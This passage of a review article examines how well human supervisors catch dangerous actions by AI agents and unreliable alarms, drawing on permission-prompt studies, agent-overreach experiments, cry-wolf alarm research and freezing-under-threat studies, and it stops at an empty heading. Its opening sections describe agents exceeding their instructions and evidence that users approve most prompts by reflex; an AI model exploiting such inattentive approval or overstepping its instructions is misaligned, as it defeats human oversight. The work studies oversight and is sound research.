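Most requests an AI agent makes to its human supervisor may be harmless, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which were not. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a request they know is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The researchers recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

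This measures the share of planted dangers that people catch, which corresponds to H. It does not measure F, because a tester who refused every prompt would also catch the dangerous one. To measure F, researchers also need to know how often testers refused safe requests. Because each tester faced only one planted command, the study could measure the group's performance but not any individual's.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what they had asked for. The overreach-blocking rate is the share of the 7 unauthorised actions that did not go ahead, and the required-completion rate is the share of the 11 required actions that did. Yan reports both rates because blocking everything would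 give a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

The result still depends on what counts as unauthorised. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but most participants approved it. They may not have noticed that the agent was exceeding its instructions, or they may have welcomed the call. Yan therefore asked participants beforehand what they would want the agent to do in several examples, and separately compared the outcomes with these preferences. The study also measured the burden of supervision by counting prompts and timing decisions. For participants who set permission rules in advance, the time included writing the rules, because leaving it out would have overstated the effort the rules saved.

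Other agents work without asking, and users step in when they want to. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent of this kind. It counts each unbroken run of user steps as one intervention. Intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. Intensity is the number of user steps divided by the number of agent steps. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step.

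Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the user takes steps 4, 5 and 10. That is two interventions, or a frequency of 0.2 per step. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43. The handback rate is 50%, because the agent carried on after step 5 but there was nothing left to do after step 10. Now suppose the user takes over at step 4 and finishes the task alone. The frequency falls to 0.1, even though the user has taken far more control, so the measures need to be read together here too. They also count steps instead of seconds, so none of them measures how quickly the user reacted.

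Users also intervene for reasons other than preventing harm. Huq and colleagues found that users stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they had not mentioned, and help with awkward menus. Some interventions, such as solving a captcha for an agent, do not override anything.

### Unknown truth, rare dangers and expected tests

Records from ordinary use often show what people did but not whether the danger was real. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and suggests that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this. Users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts at that rate, and if ten of the 1,000 were dangerous, the refusals might include all ten or none.

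Even when researchers know which alarms are true, there may be too few true alarms to measure sensitivity reliably. Suppose only 2 of an operator's 100 alarms are true and the operator makes no mistakes. H is then 100%, F is 0% and the formula gives an infinite d′. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the counts or rates. One correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe adds 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of alarms, separately for true and false alarms. It gives this operator a d′ of 3.5, or 2.6 if they miss one of the two dangers. Another common correction changes only rates of 0% or 100%. It gives the perfect operator a d′ of 3.2, the same as operator A, who missed two dangers and responded to two false alarms. Researchers can instead combine data from several people, but only if those people have similar sensitivity and bias.

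Planting dangers or making them more common gives researchers enough cases to measure, but it may change what people expect. The testers in the Anthropic study knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and most of them approved the dangerous command. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which the only task was to spot dangerous commands, and players still missed about a third. The players may have caught more because they were looking for threats, but the two groups also saw different commands, and the game's figures come from its own operator. People probably do better in tests where they expect danger than they would in ordinary work.

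### Whether trust ratings predict responses

In many studies, participants report how much they trust a system, partly because a questionnaire is easier to run than a staged emergency. Researchers disagree about whether the answers predict behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey cite two studies, from 2006 and 2007, that found a close link between trust in alarms and responses to them. They also cite a 2009 study by Bustamante, which found little evidence that trust explains why people respond less to unreliable alarms.

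Their own experiment supported Bustamante. Each volunteer used one of five alarm systems, whose alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and had no other way to check whether an alarm was right. After practising with feedback, the volunteers estimated how often alarms were right. They later marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. How often they responded correlated more strongly with their estimates (r = 0.65) than with their trust ratings (r = 0.35). Once the researchers took the estimates into account, trust did not explain the link between reliability and response.

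The pattern of trust ratings may explain the result. Trust was lowest for the system that was right half the time and higher for those that were right only 10% or 30% of the time. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the volunteers were rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is nearly always wrong is predictable, and a person can trust it in that sense while ignoring it. A question about willingness to act on the alarm might have predicted responses better.

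In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Trust ratings can also miss differences between groups. The median trust score in both of Johnson's groups was 3.38, yet the group with more at stake was more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong.

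Trust ratings give a rough idea of who tends to follow a system, but they cannot replace a record of what people did. They are even less useful for judging whether people followed it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may express great trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

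## Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms and deadlines

In a laboratory, researchers can set what share of alarms are true, whether people can check them, and how long people have to respond. They usually add a second task, because an alarm at work interrupts something else. Most volunteers are students, and most respond by clicking a button, which takes far less effort than shutting down a plant or turning an aircraft. These experiments are therefore better at showing what changes people's responses than at predicting how often a trained operator will respond.

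### Responding as often as alarms are true

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, tested how much false alarms discourage people from responding. He had 138 students switch between two computer tasks while alarms went off. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and their urgency was low, medium or high. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none. Bliss published these results with his colleagues Gilson and Deaton in 1995.

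When the alarms all sound alike, matching is a poor strategy even if a needless response is as bad as a miss. If 75% of the alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them lowers this to 62.5%, made up of true alarms answered (0.75 × 0.75) and false alarms ignored (0.25 × 0.25). Under the 5% threshold from the earlier example, all three of Bliss's alarm systems would have been worth responding to every time. With the system in which 25% of alarms were true, matching would leave three quarters of the real dangers unanswered.

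A group can also seem to match its responses to the share of alarms that are true when few of its members do. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students much the same joystick task and warning aid as in the experiment by Schuler. The aid gave 30 alarms in 100 trials, and 21 of them were true. In the first quarter of the experiment, the students followed an average of 29% of alarms without looking at the images. By the last quarter, the average had risen to 54%, closer to the 70% that were true. But by then 31 of the 41 students were split almost evenly between those who followed more than 90% of alarms without looking and those who followed fewer than 10% that way. The measure does not show whether the second group was checking the alarms or ignoring them.

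Manzey and colleagues found a similar split in the first of four experiments, which used the same kind of simulated chemical plant as Wiczorek and Manzey's study of trust. The 56 students were in five groups, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They had five seconds to respond before a container moved on, and they could not check whether an alarm was true. The students practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them the exact percentage of alarms that were true, so the split did not come simply from misjudging the alarms' reliability.

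When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, the students answered nearly all of them. When 10% were true, they answered about 16% by the second half of the experiment. The averages for the three least reliable systems were close to perfect matching, which means answering the same percentage of alarms as are true, but the 35 students who used those systems varied widely. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another sixteen answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some mostly responded more often than matching would predict, such as answering 66% of alarms when half were true.

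The sixteen participants who ignored almost every alarm showed an extreme cry-wolf effect, but most of them were not making a mistake. The experiment awarded two points for a right decision about a container and deducted two for a wrong one, so responding was the better choice only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. Ignoring alarms that were true 10% or 30% of the time therefore earned the most points and left more time for the other task. The same behaviour could be disastrous in a real chemical plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a needless repair. A trained operator who knows this might respond quite differently from a student collecting points. Manzey and colleagues think operators should not have to make this judgement when alarms are mostly false, nobody can check them and a miss would be dangerous. In such cases, they recommend binding orders to respond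 to every alarm.

False alarms can also make people slower to respond. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Someone who expects an alarm to be false has a good reason to finish what they are doing before responding.

### When people can check

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check an alarm by looking at a picture of the heat inside a container, which always showed correctly whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task. The researchers expected students to check most often when half the alarms were true.

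The students checked most alarms in every group except the one whose alarms were 90% true. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them, and none ignored 90%. The cry-wolf effect had almost disappeared. As a result, students made more correct decisions about alarms that were usually false than about alarms that were usually true. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms in the 10% group, where they checked nearly everything, and on 82% in the 70% group, where they accepted more alarms without checking.

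Manzey and colleagues call this behaviour "over-checking", because time spent on checks was time lost from the other task. The experiment's scoring suggests that most of the checking was sensible and that the label fits only the least reliable system. In the 10% group, about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm, and about four of those alarms were true. A student who ignored a true alarm lost two points instead of gaining two, so checking every alarm could earn about 16 points more than ignoring them all. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students completed an average of 14 fewer orders for chemicals than similar groups in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. Checking therefore probably lost the 10% group slightly more points than it earned. In the 30% group, about 14 of 47 alarms were true, so checking could earn nearly 60 points. These figures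 are rough, because they compare different students and use an average for the three groups.

The students treated the two kinds of error differently. When 90% of alarms were true, they often responded at once and accepted a one in ten chance that the response was needless. When only 10% were true, they would not accept a one in ten chance of missing a fault, although either error lost them two points. The story about a chemical plant may have made a missed fault seem worse than a two-point loss. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following a machine than one made by ignoring it. Either way, the students were reluctant to do nothing after an alarm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of danger made people passive.

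In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect the pressure as well as the temperature, which raised the time for a check from about eight seconds to 14. They checked only slightly less often, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Other experiments also suggest that being able to check makes people less likely to respond to all alarms or none. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss reviewed several of his own studies in 2003 and found that up to 52% of people did this when they could not check, compared with at most 12% when they could.

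In these experiments, checking an alarm always gave the correct answer, and participants could lose only points by waiting for it. A real operator may have to consult several instruments that disagree while the fault gets worse. The results support giving operators a quick and trustworthy way to check an alarm, but they do not show how people would use a slow or unreliable one.

### A heavier workload

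Giving participants more work did bring back the cry-wolf effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had to replace the plant's coolant as well as order chemicals and respond to alarms. Checks took the same time as in the second experiment. The table gives the most common response in three of the four experiments.

| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
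|---:|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 50% | Evenly split | Check | Check |
| 70% | Respond | Check | Respond |
| 90% | Respond | Respond | Respond |

The busier students seem to have saved time by skipping the checks they thought least useful, and then followed or ignored the alarm according to how often it had been right. An alarm they did not answer within five seconds also counted as ignored, but lack of time does not explain the results. All five groups had the same extra work, so if students had been too busy to respond, every group should have left many alarms unanswered, and only the 10% group did.

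This is closer to the strategy that would have earned them the most points, but it would be dangerous if a missed fault were much worse than a needless repair. It also makes the second experiment less reassuring about real control rooms. An operator who has an excellent way to check an alarm may still stop using it on a busy day, particularly if the alarm is usually false. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bliss and Dunn that also found a stronger cry-wolf effect when people had more to do.

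### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance. If this pattern holds generally, designers who lower the alarm threshold to avoid misses may lose some of the reliance they hoped to gain.

The blurred-image experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues provides some of the clearest evidence for this asymmetry. Students made no use of green "no threat" cues when only 75% of the red "threat" cues were right. One explanation was that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, because a system that misses something stays silent. The researchers therefore showed a cue before every image and told students after each answer whether it was right. The asymmetry remained, so it does not depend on false alarms being more visible. Students may still have paid more attention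 to red cues than to green ones, however.

The students would have been more accurate if they had copied every cue instead of doubting some of them. With the weaker cues, they reached a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 to 1.6, whereas copying would have given them 1.9. With the stronger cues, they reached 2.1 to 2.4, and copying would have given 3.0. They did worse because they gave too much weight to their own view of the image.

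Manzey and colleagues found no such asymmetry in any of their four experiments. In the first, every student in the three groups with the most reliable green lights left nearly all of them unchecked, even though between 50% and 90% of those groups' alarms were false. In the second, students whose green lights were right 98% of the time almost never checked them, but those whose green lights were right 93% of the time checked about 40%. The 93% group had fewer false alarms, so false alarms cannot explain why it relied on the system less, and a few misses had a much larger effect.

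These experiments were not a good test of the asymmetry, though, because the researchers changed the predictive value of the alarms by changing how many containers were faulty. When faults were rare, most alarms were false but silence was almost always right. The greater accuracy of silence could therefore have hidden any loss of reliance caused by false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the reliability of one cue while holding the other constant.

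In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurred picture of nine digits for one second, along with a cue about whether it contained a 3. The students could then answer or give up two points to look again for three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look that revealed the answer was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above 10%. For one group, both kinds of cue were right 80% of the time. For a second group, only 60% of the cues indicating a 3 were right, and for a third, only 60% of the cues indicating no 3 were right.

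Overall, students looked again more often after "no target" cues, even in the first group, where both cues were equally reliable. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as support for the idea that people especially dislike missing something. But students may also have looked again because it takes longer to confirm that a 3 is absent, which requires reading all nine digits, than to find one that is present. One second might be enough time to find a 3 but not to rule it out. This could also explain why students showed the same preference when the researchers described the task as sorting two harmless kinds of tissue, in which neither answer was a miss.

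The effect of false alarms on a person's other work is equally uncertain. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, according to Schuler, people using an aid prone to false alarms did worse on a tracking task than people whose aid was prone to misses or people who had no aid. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found the reverse. They had 24 student pilots keep a cursor on target, as a simple substitute for flying, while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the time. For half the pilots, it made as many false alarms as misses, and for the other half, four times as many. The pilots with more false alarms steered more accurately and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.4 compared with 1.9.

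When steering was easy, these pilots took about a second longer to respond, but when it was difficult the extra false alarms made no clear difference to their response time. The delay may have made their judgments more accurate, because it is easier to tell whether two aircraft will come too close when they are nearer each other. Wickens and Colcombe suggest this as a partial explanation, but they still find the size of the improvement puzzling.

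The weak cry-wolf effect is less puzzling because the two groups had almost equally good reasons to believe an alert. About half of all the aircraft were on a collision course, so 72% of alerts were true even in the group with more false alarms, compared with 78% in the other. Wickens and Colcombe warn that conflicts are rare in real cockpits, so fewer than half of alerts may be true there and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger. Student pilots are closer to trained operators than most volunteers are, but their training would not have made up for this difference between the experiment's alarms and real ones.

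The evidence that false alarms reduce reliance is therefore mixed. People seem more willing to risk a needless response than a miss, even when both lose them the same number of points. This preference could make them doubt a system's silence after any kind of error, but so could the difficulty of confirming that nothing is wrong, and most of these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

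### The size of the effects across studies

Schuler's meta-analysis combined 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people used an unreliable aid while doing another task. For every increase of ten percentage points in the share of alarms that were correct, people followed about 7 percentage points more of them without checking. For the same increase in the share of silences that were correct, people relied on silence without checking about 9 percentage points more often. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. On average, people followed 44% of alarms without checking and relied on silence without checking 60% of the time.

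People checked less as systems became more reliable. A ten-point improvement in the predictive value of alarms reduced checking by about 5 points, and the same improvement in the reliability of silence reduced it by about 9. These results hint that people may be more sensitive to misses than to false alarms when they can check, but the figures for alarms come from only three publications and those for silence from two.

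A slope of about 7 points in ten could arise because people match probabilities, or because some people follow every alarm, others follow none, and more people follow every alarm when alarms are more reliable. Averages from 22 studies cannot show which of these is happening. They also cannot settle the dispute about the asymmetry, because Schuler compared responses to alarms with the reliability of alarms, and responses to silence with the reliability of silence. To test whether false alarms reduce reliance, he would have had to compare responses to silence with the reliability of alarms.

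The meta-analysis also estimates that people follow an alarm more often than they check it once about 70% of alarms are true, and that they do the same with silence once about 60% of silences mean safety. Schuler concludes that people check at appropriate times, because an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon found that aids do more harm than good when they are right less than about 70% of the time. This conclusion is too general, because the value of a check also depends on how harmful a miss, a needless response and a delay would be. The 70% figure describes what people did in a handful of laboratory tasks and is not a suitable rule for operators.

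### What a deadline changes

All of these experiments had time limits of some kind, but few varied the limit to measure its effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did so in *Stuck on Suggestions*, with 28 trained pathology experts instead of students. The experts looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the help of an AI system's estimates. Each time, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

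The AI system improved the experts' estimates overall and partly offset the harm time pressure did to their unaided work. But in about 7% of cases, experts who had been right on their own adopted a wrong answer from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical specialities found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

The experts also gave the AI's estimates more weight when they were short of time. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one, which still counted for slightly more under time pressure. Even without time pressure, the AI's estimate had more influence than advice usually has. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice they receive.

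As in Johnson's experiment, some apparent switches to a wrong answer may have been ordinary inconsistency between two attempts. Such inconsistency is less likely to explain why the AI's estimates influenced answers more under time pressure, because random changes would not consistently move answers towards the AI's estimates.

Earlier experiments on deadlines produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. A possible explanation is that people under a deadline keep whichever answer came first. Someone who saw the machine's answer before forming their own would have no time to move away from it, while someone who had already decided would have no time to reconsider.

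The pathology experiment is compatible with this idea. The experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and had probably forgotten most of them, so the AI's answer may have been the first they had to work with. But time pressure also made the experts' unaided estimates worse, so the AI's estimates deserved more weight when time was short. A simpler explanation is that the experts understood this and adjusted sensibly. The larger errors would then have come from a policy that was right on average.

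In the chemical plant experiments, extra work made students in the 70% group follow alarms more often, but it made those in the 10% group ignore more of them. The students fell back on what they already believed about the system, which favoured the alarm only when it was usually right. These results count against the idea that order is all that matters. The alarm always came first, and the students had no earlier answer of their own to preserve. If people who are short of time simply keep the first answer they see, extra work should have made every group follow alarms more often.

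Extra work is not quite the same as a shorter deadline, since the students still had five seconds to respond to each alarm. A proper test would vary the deadline, whether people answer before or after the machine, and whether they trust it. Until such a test is done, the most plausible explanation is that people who are short of time don't check the alarms, so whether they obey or override them depends on what they already thought of the system.

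In the pathology experiment, experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Students who have just learned a task may therefore defer to a machine more readily than people who do it for a living. But the participants estimated percentages from still images and didn't have to stop anything, which is very different from responding to an alarm that may require immediate action.

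### Higher stakes

If people hesitate because they fear a bad outcome, raising the stakes should change how they respond. In his dissertation, Bliss reports that students responded at different rates to alarms of different urgency, but he describes the effect as modest. However, the alarms differed only in their intended urgency, and students could ignore them without coming to any harm.

Wiczorek and Meyer also made the task seem more serious for half of their students, who believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that showed red and green cues. The others believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid that showed two shades of blue. The points were the same for both groups, but the students who were screening for cancer looked again more often. Nearly all of this difference came from students whose alarms were right only 60% of the time. Among them,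 those told the cancer story looked again more than any other group, and those told the tissue story looked again less than any other group. The story made no clear difference with the other two systems.

Higher stakes seem to have been less helpful in Johnson's experiment with the invented bone disease, where the high-stakes group took longer but was more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. In both experiments, people who thought more was at stake put in more effort. The results may have differed because the students looking for a 3 could get a second look at the picture, which gave them new information, while Johnson's volunteers could only think for longer about the evidence they already had. Some of the volunteers may have decided that it was safer to agree with the AI.

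This explanation is tentative because the experiments differed in many other ways. For example, Johnson changed both the story and the money, while Wiczorek and Meyer changed the story and the colours. If the explanation is right, higher stakes should lead to more checking when a useful check is available and to more deference when it is not, which researchers could test. An operator with a few seconds and no second instrument would then obey more serious alarms more often, whether or not they were true.

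## Experiments on acting under threat

Psychologists who study fear put volunteers under threat, usually of an electric shock, and measure how quickly and how well they act. The volunteers in the alarm experiments faced no danger themselves, though some were told that a patient's life was at stake.

These experiments can test the claim that danger makes people reluctant to act. The claim could mean that danger suppresses movement in general, in which case a frightened supervisor would be slow to press any stop button. It could also mean that people avoid whatever seems dangerous, in which case the supervisor would hesitate only if stopping the machine seemed riskier than letting it run.

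### How freezing works

In 2007, a man with a knife attacked and seriously wounded an officer in an Amsterdam police office. She froze for a moment, then shot him dead. Roelofs (2017), in *Freeze for action*, notes that a longer pause might have led to more injuries, and that shooting immediately might have prevented some of hers.

Research on animals, mostly rats, has shown how freezing works. The amygdala, which responds to threats, activates the periaqueductal grey, a small region of the midbrain. One part of this region slows the heart through the vagus nerve, holds back movement and blocks the urge to fight or flee. The muscles stay tense because the body is still preparing for effort. Roelofs describes freezing as a brake on a motor system that is already active. When researchers blocked this part of the midbrain in rats, fear still raised the rats' blood pressure and tensed their muscles,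 but they kept moving and their hearts did not slow. Once the brake comes off, the heart speeds up and the animal can fight or flee. Connections between the front of the brain and the amygdala seem to control this change.

Freezing in human experiments is much milder than the everyday word suggests. Volunteers stand on a platform that measures their sway while sensors record their heartbeat. Those who freeze sway slightly less and their hearts beat slightly slower, but they can still press a button within half a second. Roelofs distinguishes freezing from tonic immobility, or "playing dead", in which an animal becomes unresponsive, for example after a predator has caught it.

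### Whether freezing prepares people to act

Roelofs reports a 2016 experiment by Gladwin and colleagues in which participants faced an on-screen opponent who drew either a gun or a phone. Participants could shoot the opponent when they were armed, but could not prevent the shock when they were unarmed. They froze more when they were armed, and their hearts slowed further as the moment to respond approached. This suggests that freezing is not a helpless reaction, since it was stronger when participants could act against the danger.

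Rösler and Gamer (2019), in *Freezing of gaze during action preparation under threat imminence*, tested 50 young adults who could sometimes escape an unpleasant stimulus. When escape was possible, their hearts slowed and they looked around the screen less, and both changes predicted how quickly they escaped.

This kind of preparation may make it harder to check an alarm, because a person whose eyes move less could overlook a second instrument. Roelofs also describes an experiment in which the threat of a shock made people better at judging the tilt of coarse patterns but worse at judging that of fine ones. A frightened operator might therefore press a button quickly but struggle to read the small text beside it, although neither experiment tested this.

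### Shooting under threat of shock

Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, ran a similar shooting task with 22 civilians and then with 54 Dutch police recruits. Each trial began with one of two opponents, and participants knew from which one appeared whether a mistake would bring a shock. After 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, the opponent drew a gun or a phone.

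Participants had to press a button to shoot before the opponent fired if the opponent was holding a gun, and not shoot if it was a phone. At first, they had about half a second to respond. With the threatening opponent, participants received a shock if they shot too late, too early or at someone holding a phone. With the other opponent, they only saw a picture as feedback for the same mistakes. The researchers kept adjusting the time limit so that participants would be too slow about half the time.

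Participants' hearts slowed while they waited and sped up after the opponent drew. The recruits' hearts slowed more when a shock was possible, and in a separate session on the platform they also swayed less. The civilians showed no clear difference in slowing, but there may have been too few of them to detect one.

The threat of a shock made both the recruits and the civilians shoot faster and more accurately when the opponent drew a gun. When the opponent drew a phone, the recruits wrongly shot more often under threat, while the civilians' accuracy did not clearly change.

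Brain scans supported the idea that freezing prepares people to act. Participants with more activity around the periaqueductal grey during the wait were faster on the trials they got right (correlations with response time were −0.43 for civilians and −0.37 for recruits). This activity did not predict mistakes. Recruits who swayed less while waiting also tended to speed up more under threat. But these correlations compare different people, so they do not show that freezing made anyone faster. People who concentrate harder might both stand stiller and respond sooner.

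Shooting faster may have reduced the total number of shocks despite the extra mistakes. Suppose a participant faces 50 guns and 50 phones, shoots too late at 25 of the guns and wrongly shoots at two of the phones. That participant receives 27 shocks. If shooting faster reduces the late shots to 20 but doubles the wrong ones to four, the total falls to 24. The adjustments to the time limit would have cancelled some of this gain, but probably not all, because the researchers based them on response times with both opponents. In an earlier study by Patton of the kind of decision that soldiers and police officers face, participants said they had shot at every target because this seemed the best way to avoid being "shot".

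Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues (2026), in *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, used a modified version of the task with 235 people. The threat of a shock again made participants faster, but only by about a hundredth of a second (0.37 seconds instead of 0.38). It also made them less accurate:

| | No shock possible | Shock possible |
|---|---:|---:|
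| Correctly shot when the opponent drew a gun | 88% | 85% |
| Correctly held fire when the opponent drew a phone | 97% | 84% |

Unlike Hashemi's participants, these people did slightly worse under threat even when shooting was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.1 to 2.1 and response bias (c) fell from 0.35 to about zero, meaning that participants became worse at telling when they should shoot and readier to do so.

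Freezing during the wait cannot explain this difference, because participants in this version did not know whether a mistake could bring a shock until the opponent appeared at the end of the wait. They had therefore prepared for both opponents in the same way.

Trained soldiers did not hesitate under threat either. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, had 79 male soldiers use camouflage to tell enemies from friends among approaching figures in virtual reality. Each mistake brought a shock from a belt around the soldier's torso in one session and only a vibration in the other. When they faced shocks, the soldiers shot enemies from about 5% further away, which means they decided sooner. They were also less confident in their decisions, rating them 3.3 out of 5 on average instead of 3.8.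 Neither their ability to tell enemies from friends nor their response bias clearly changed.

This is weak evidence about fear, because the soldiers were hardly afraid. Their average anxiety score, on a scale from 20 to 80, was 33 after the session with shocks and 32 after the session with vibrations. Each session included only 15 decisions about whether to shoot, and the difference in distance was not clear in a second analysis that used only some of the camouflage patterns. Unclear camouflage had a larger effect than the shocks. It raised the share of friends the soldiers shot from about 12% to 28%, whether or not they faced shocks.

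### When acting brings the danger closer

In the shooting task, people could often avoid a shock by acting quickly. *Defensive freezing and its relation to approach–avoidance decision-making under threat* (Klaassen, Held and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which acting could either reduce or increase the danger. On each trial, 42 volunteers saw an offer of one to five euros paired with one to five shocks. A target then moved across the screen, and they chose whether to approach or avoid it. Approaching gave them a 40% chance of the money and a 40% chance of the shocks, while avoiding reduced both chances to 10%.

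When the target moved towards the volunteers, they could avoid it by pressing a button or approach it by doing nothing. When it moved away, the effects of pressing and doing nothing were reversed. If people only avoid danger, more shocks should make them press more often when the target moves towards them and less often when it moves away. If danger suppresses movement, more shocks should make them press less often in both cases.

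The volunteers mostly avoided danger, and when more shocks were at stake, they avoided the target more often, even if they had to press the button to do so, and pressed it faster. But the number of shocks had a stronger effect when they could avoid the target by doing nothing, so higher stakes led to more passive choices overall. In the researchers' statistical model, the general effect of the shocks on avoidance was at least twice as large as the difference between the two situations. Danger therefore seems to have discouraged movement a little, as well as making people avoid the target.

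| Situation | Effect of pressing the button | Effect of greater threat |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent draws a gun | Prevents a shock, if quick enough | Faster shooting |
| Opponent draws a phone | Causes a shock | More wrong shots among the recruits and in the 2026 study |
| Target moves towards the volunteer | Cuts the chance of shocks from 40% to 10% | More pressing |
| Target moves away | Raises the chance of shocks from 10% to 40% | Less pressing |

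The difference between the two experiments therefore depends mostly on whether acting removes the danger or invites it. That does not explain why people shot more often at opponents holding phones, which brought the shock they wanted to avoid, but time pressure probably does. Participants in the shooting task had about half a second and had already prepared to shoot, so the threat made them more likely to fire unintentionally. Klaassen's volunteers had several seconds to consider each offer before the target moved.

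People also seem to become more restrained when acting has no effect on the danger. Cantelon and colleagues cite several experiments in which the threat of unpredictable shocks made people better at holding back a response. In *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance*, the threat of a shock made people worse at pressing a button to avoid a loss, compared with pressing it to win. The threat did not have this effect in trials of the same experiment where people had to lift a finger instead. A frightened operator might therefore find it easier to stop a machine by letting go of a control than by pressing one, but that would need to be tested separately.

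This small bias towards inaction may be inborn. According to *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, a review of research on reactions to punishment, frightened rats usually freeze and can learn only a few other ways to avoid being hurt. Repeated shocks sometimes make them freeze more.

Freezing did not explain the passive choices in Klaassen's experiment, though. Volunteers whose hearts slowed more on a given trial were no more likely to choose inaction, and they responded slightly faster. Klaassen and colleagues also modelled the value of approaching as

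m^a − s^b + k × (m^a × s^b)

where m is the amount of money, s is the number of shocks, and a, b and k are numbers fitted to each person's choices. The model predicted choices better when it also included heart rate and each person's general tendency to press or do nothing. People whose hearts slowed more under threat seemed to give less weight to the money and shocks when a choice went against their usual tendency. The researchers present this last result as exploratory, and it would not have been statistically significant if they had corrected for testing three such correlations.

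### What the freezing experiments leave out

Koppold and colleagues warn that the great majority of studies of human freezing give participants no action to take. Volunteers look at upsetting pictures or videos, and they still sway less and their hearts slow. Freezing may therefore be a general reaction to threat that sometimes helps people act, or people may prepare to act even when no action is possible. These studies cannot distinguish between the two explanations or show whether freezing delays a response.

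The 2026 study has a related problem. Its participants swayed less when a threat might be coming than when they knew they were safe, but they also had nothing to do in the safe condition. Fear, getting ready to shoot, or both could have reduced their sway. Hashemi and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the same decision with both opponents.

The threats in these experiments were also mild. Volunteers helped to set the strength of the shock and could leave. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 studies, describes one scenario with an armed attacker in which officers' heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats per minute. Cantelon's soldiers averaged 90 while they faced shocks and 83 when they did not. Physical effort may explain part of the officers' increase, but the gap suggests that these experiments reproduce little of a real emergency.

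People who freeze more strongly under threat usually respond faster, but Livermore, Klaassen and colleagues (2021), in *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat*, suggest that freezing may help only when the threat is moderate. Greater fear might reverse the effect. They point out that some rats fail to learn how to escape a shock because they keep freezing, and that damage to the part of the amygdala that triggers freezing makes these rats more likely to escape. One possible reason for the difference is that animal researchers measure how long freezing lasts, while human researchers measure how strong it is. A brief, strong freeze could help someone get ready to act, whereas a long one would use up the time available.

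### Harm by action and harm by inaction

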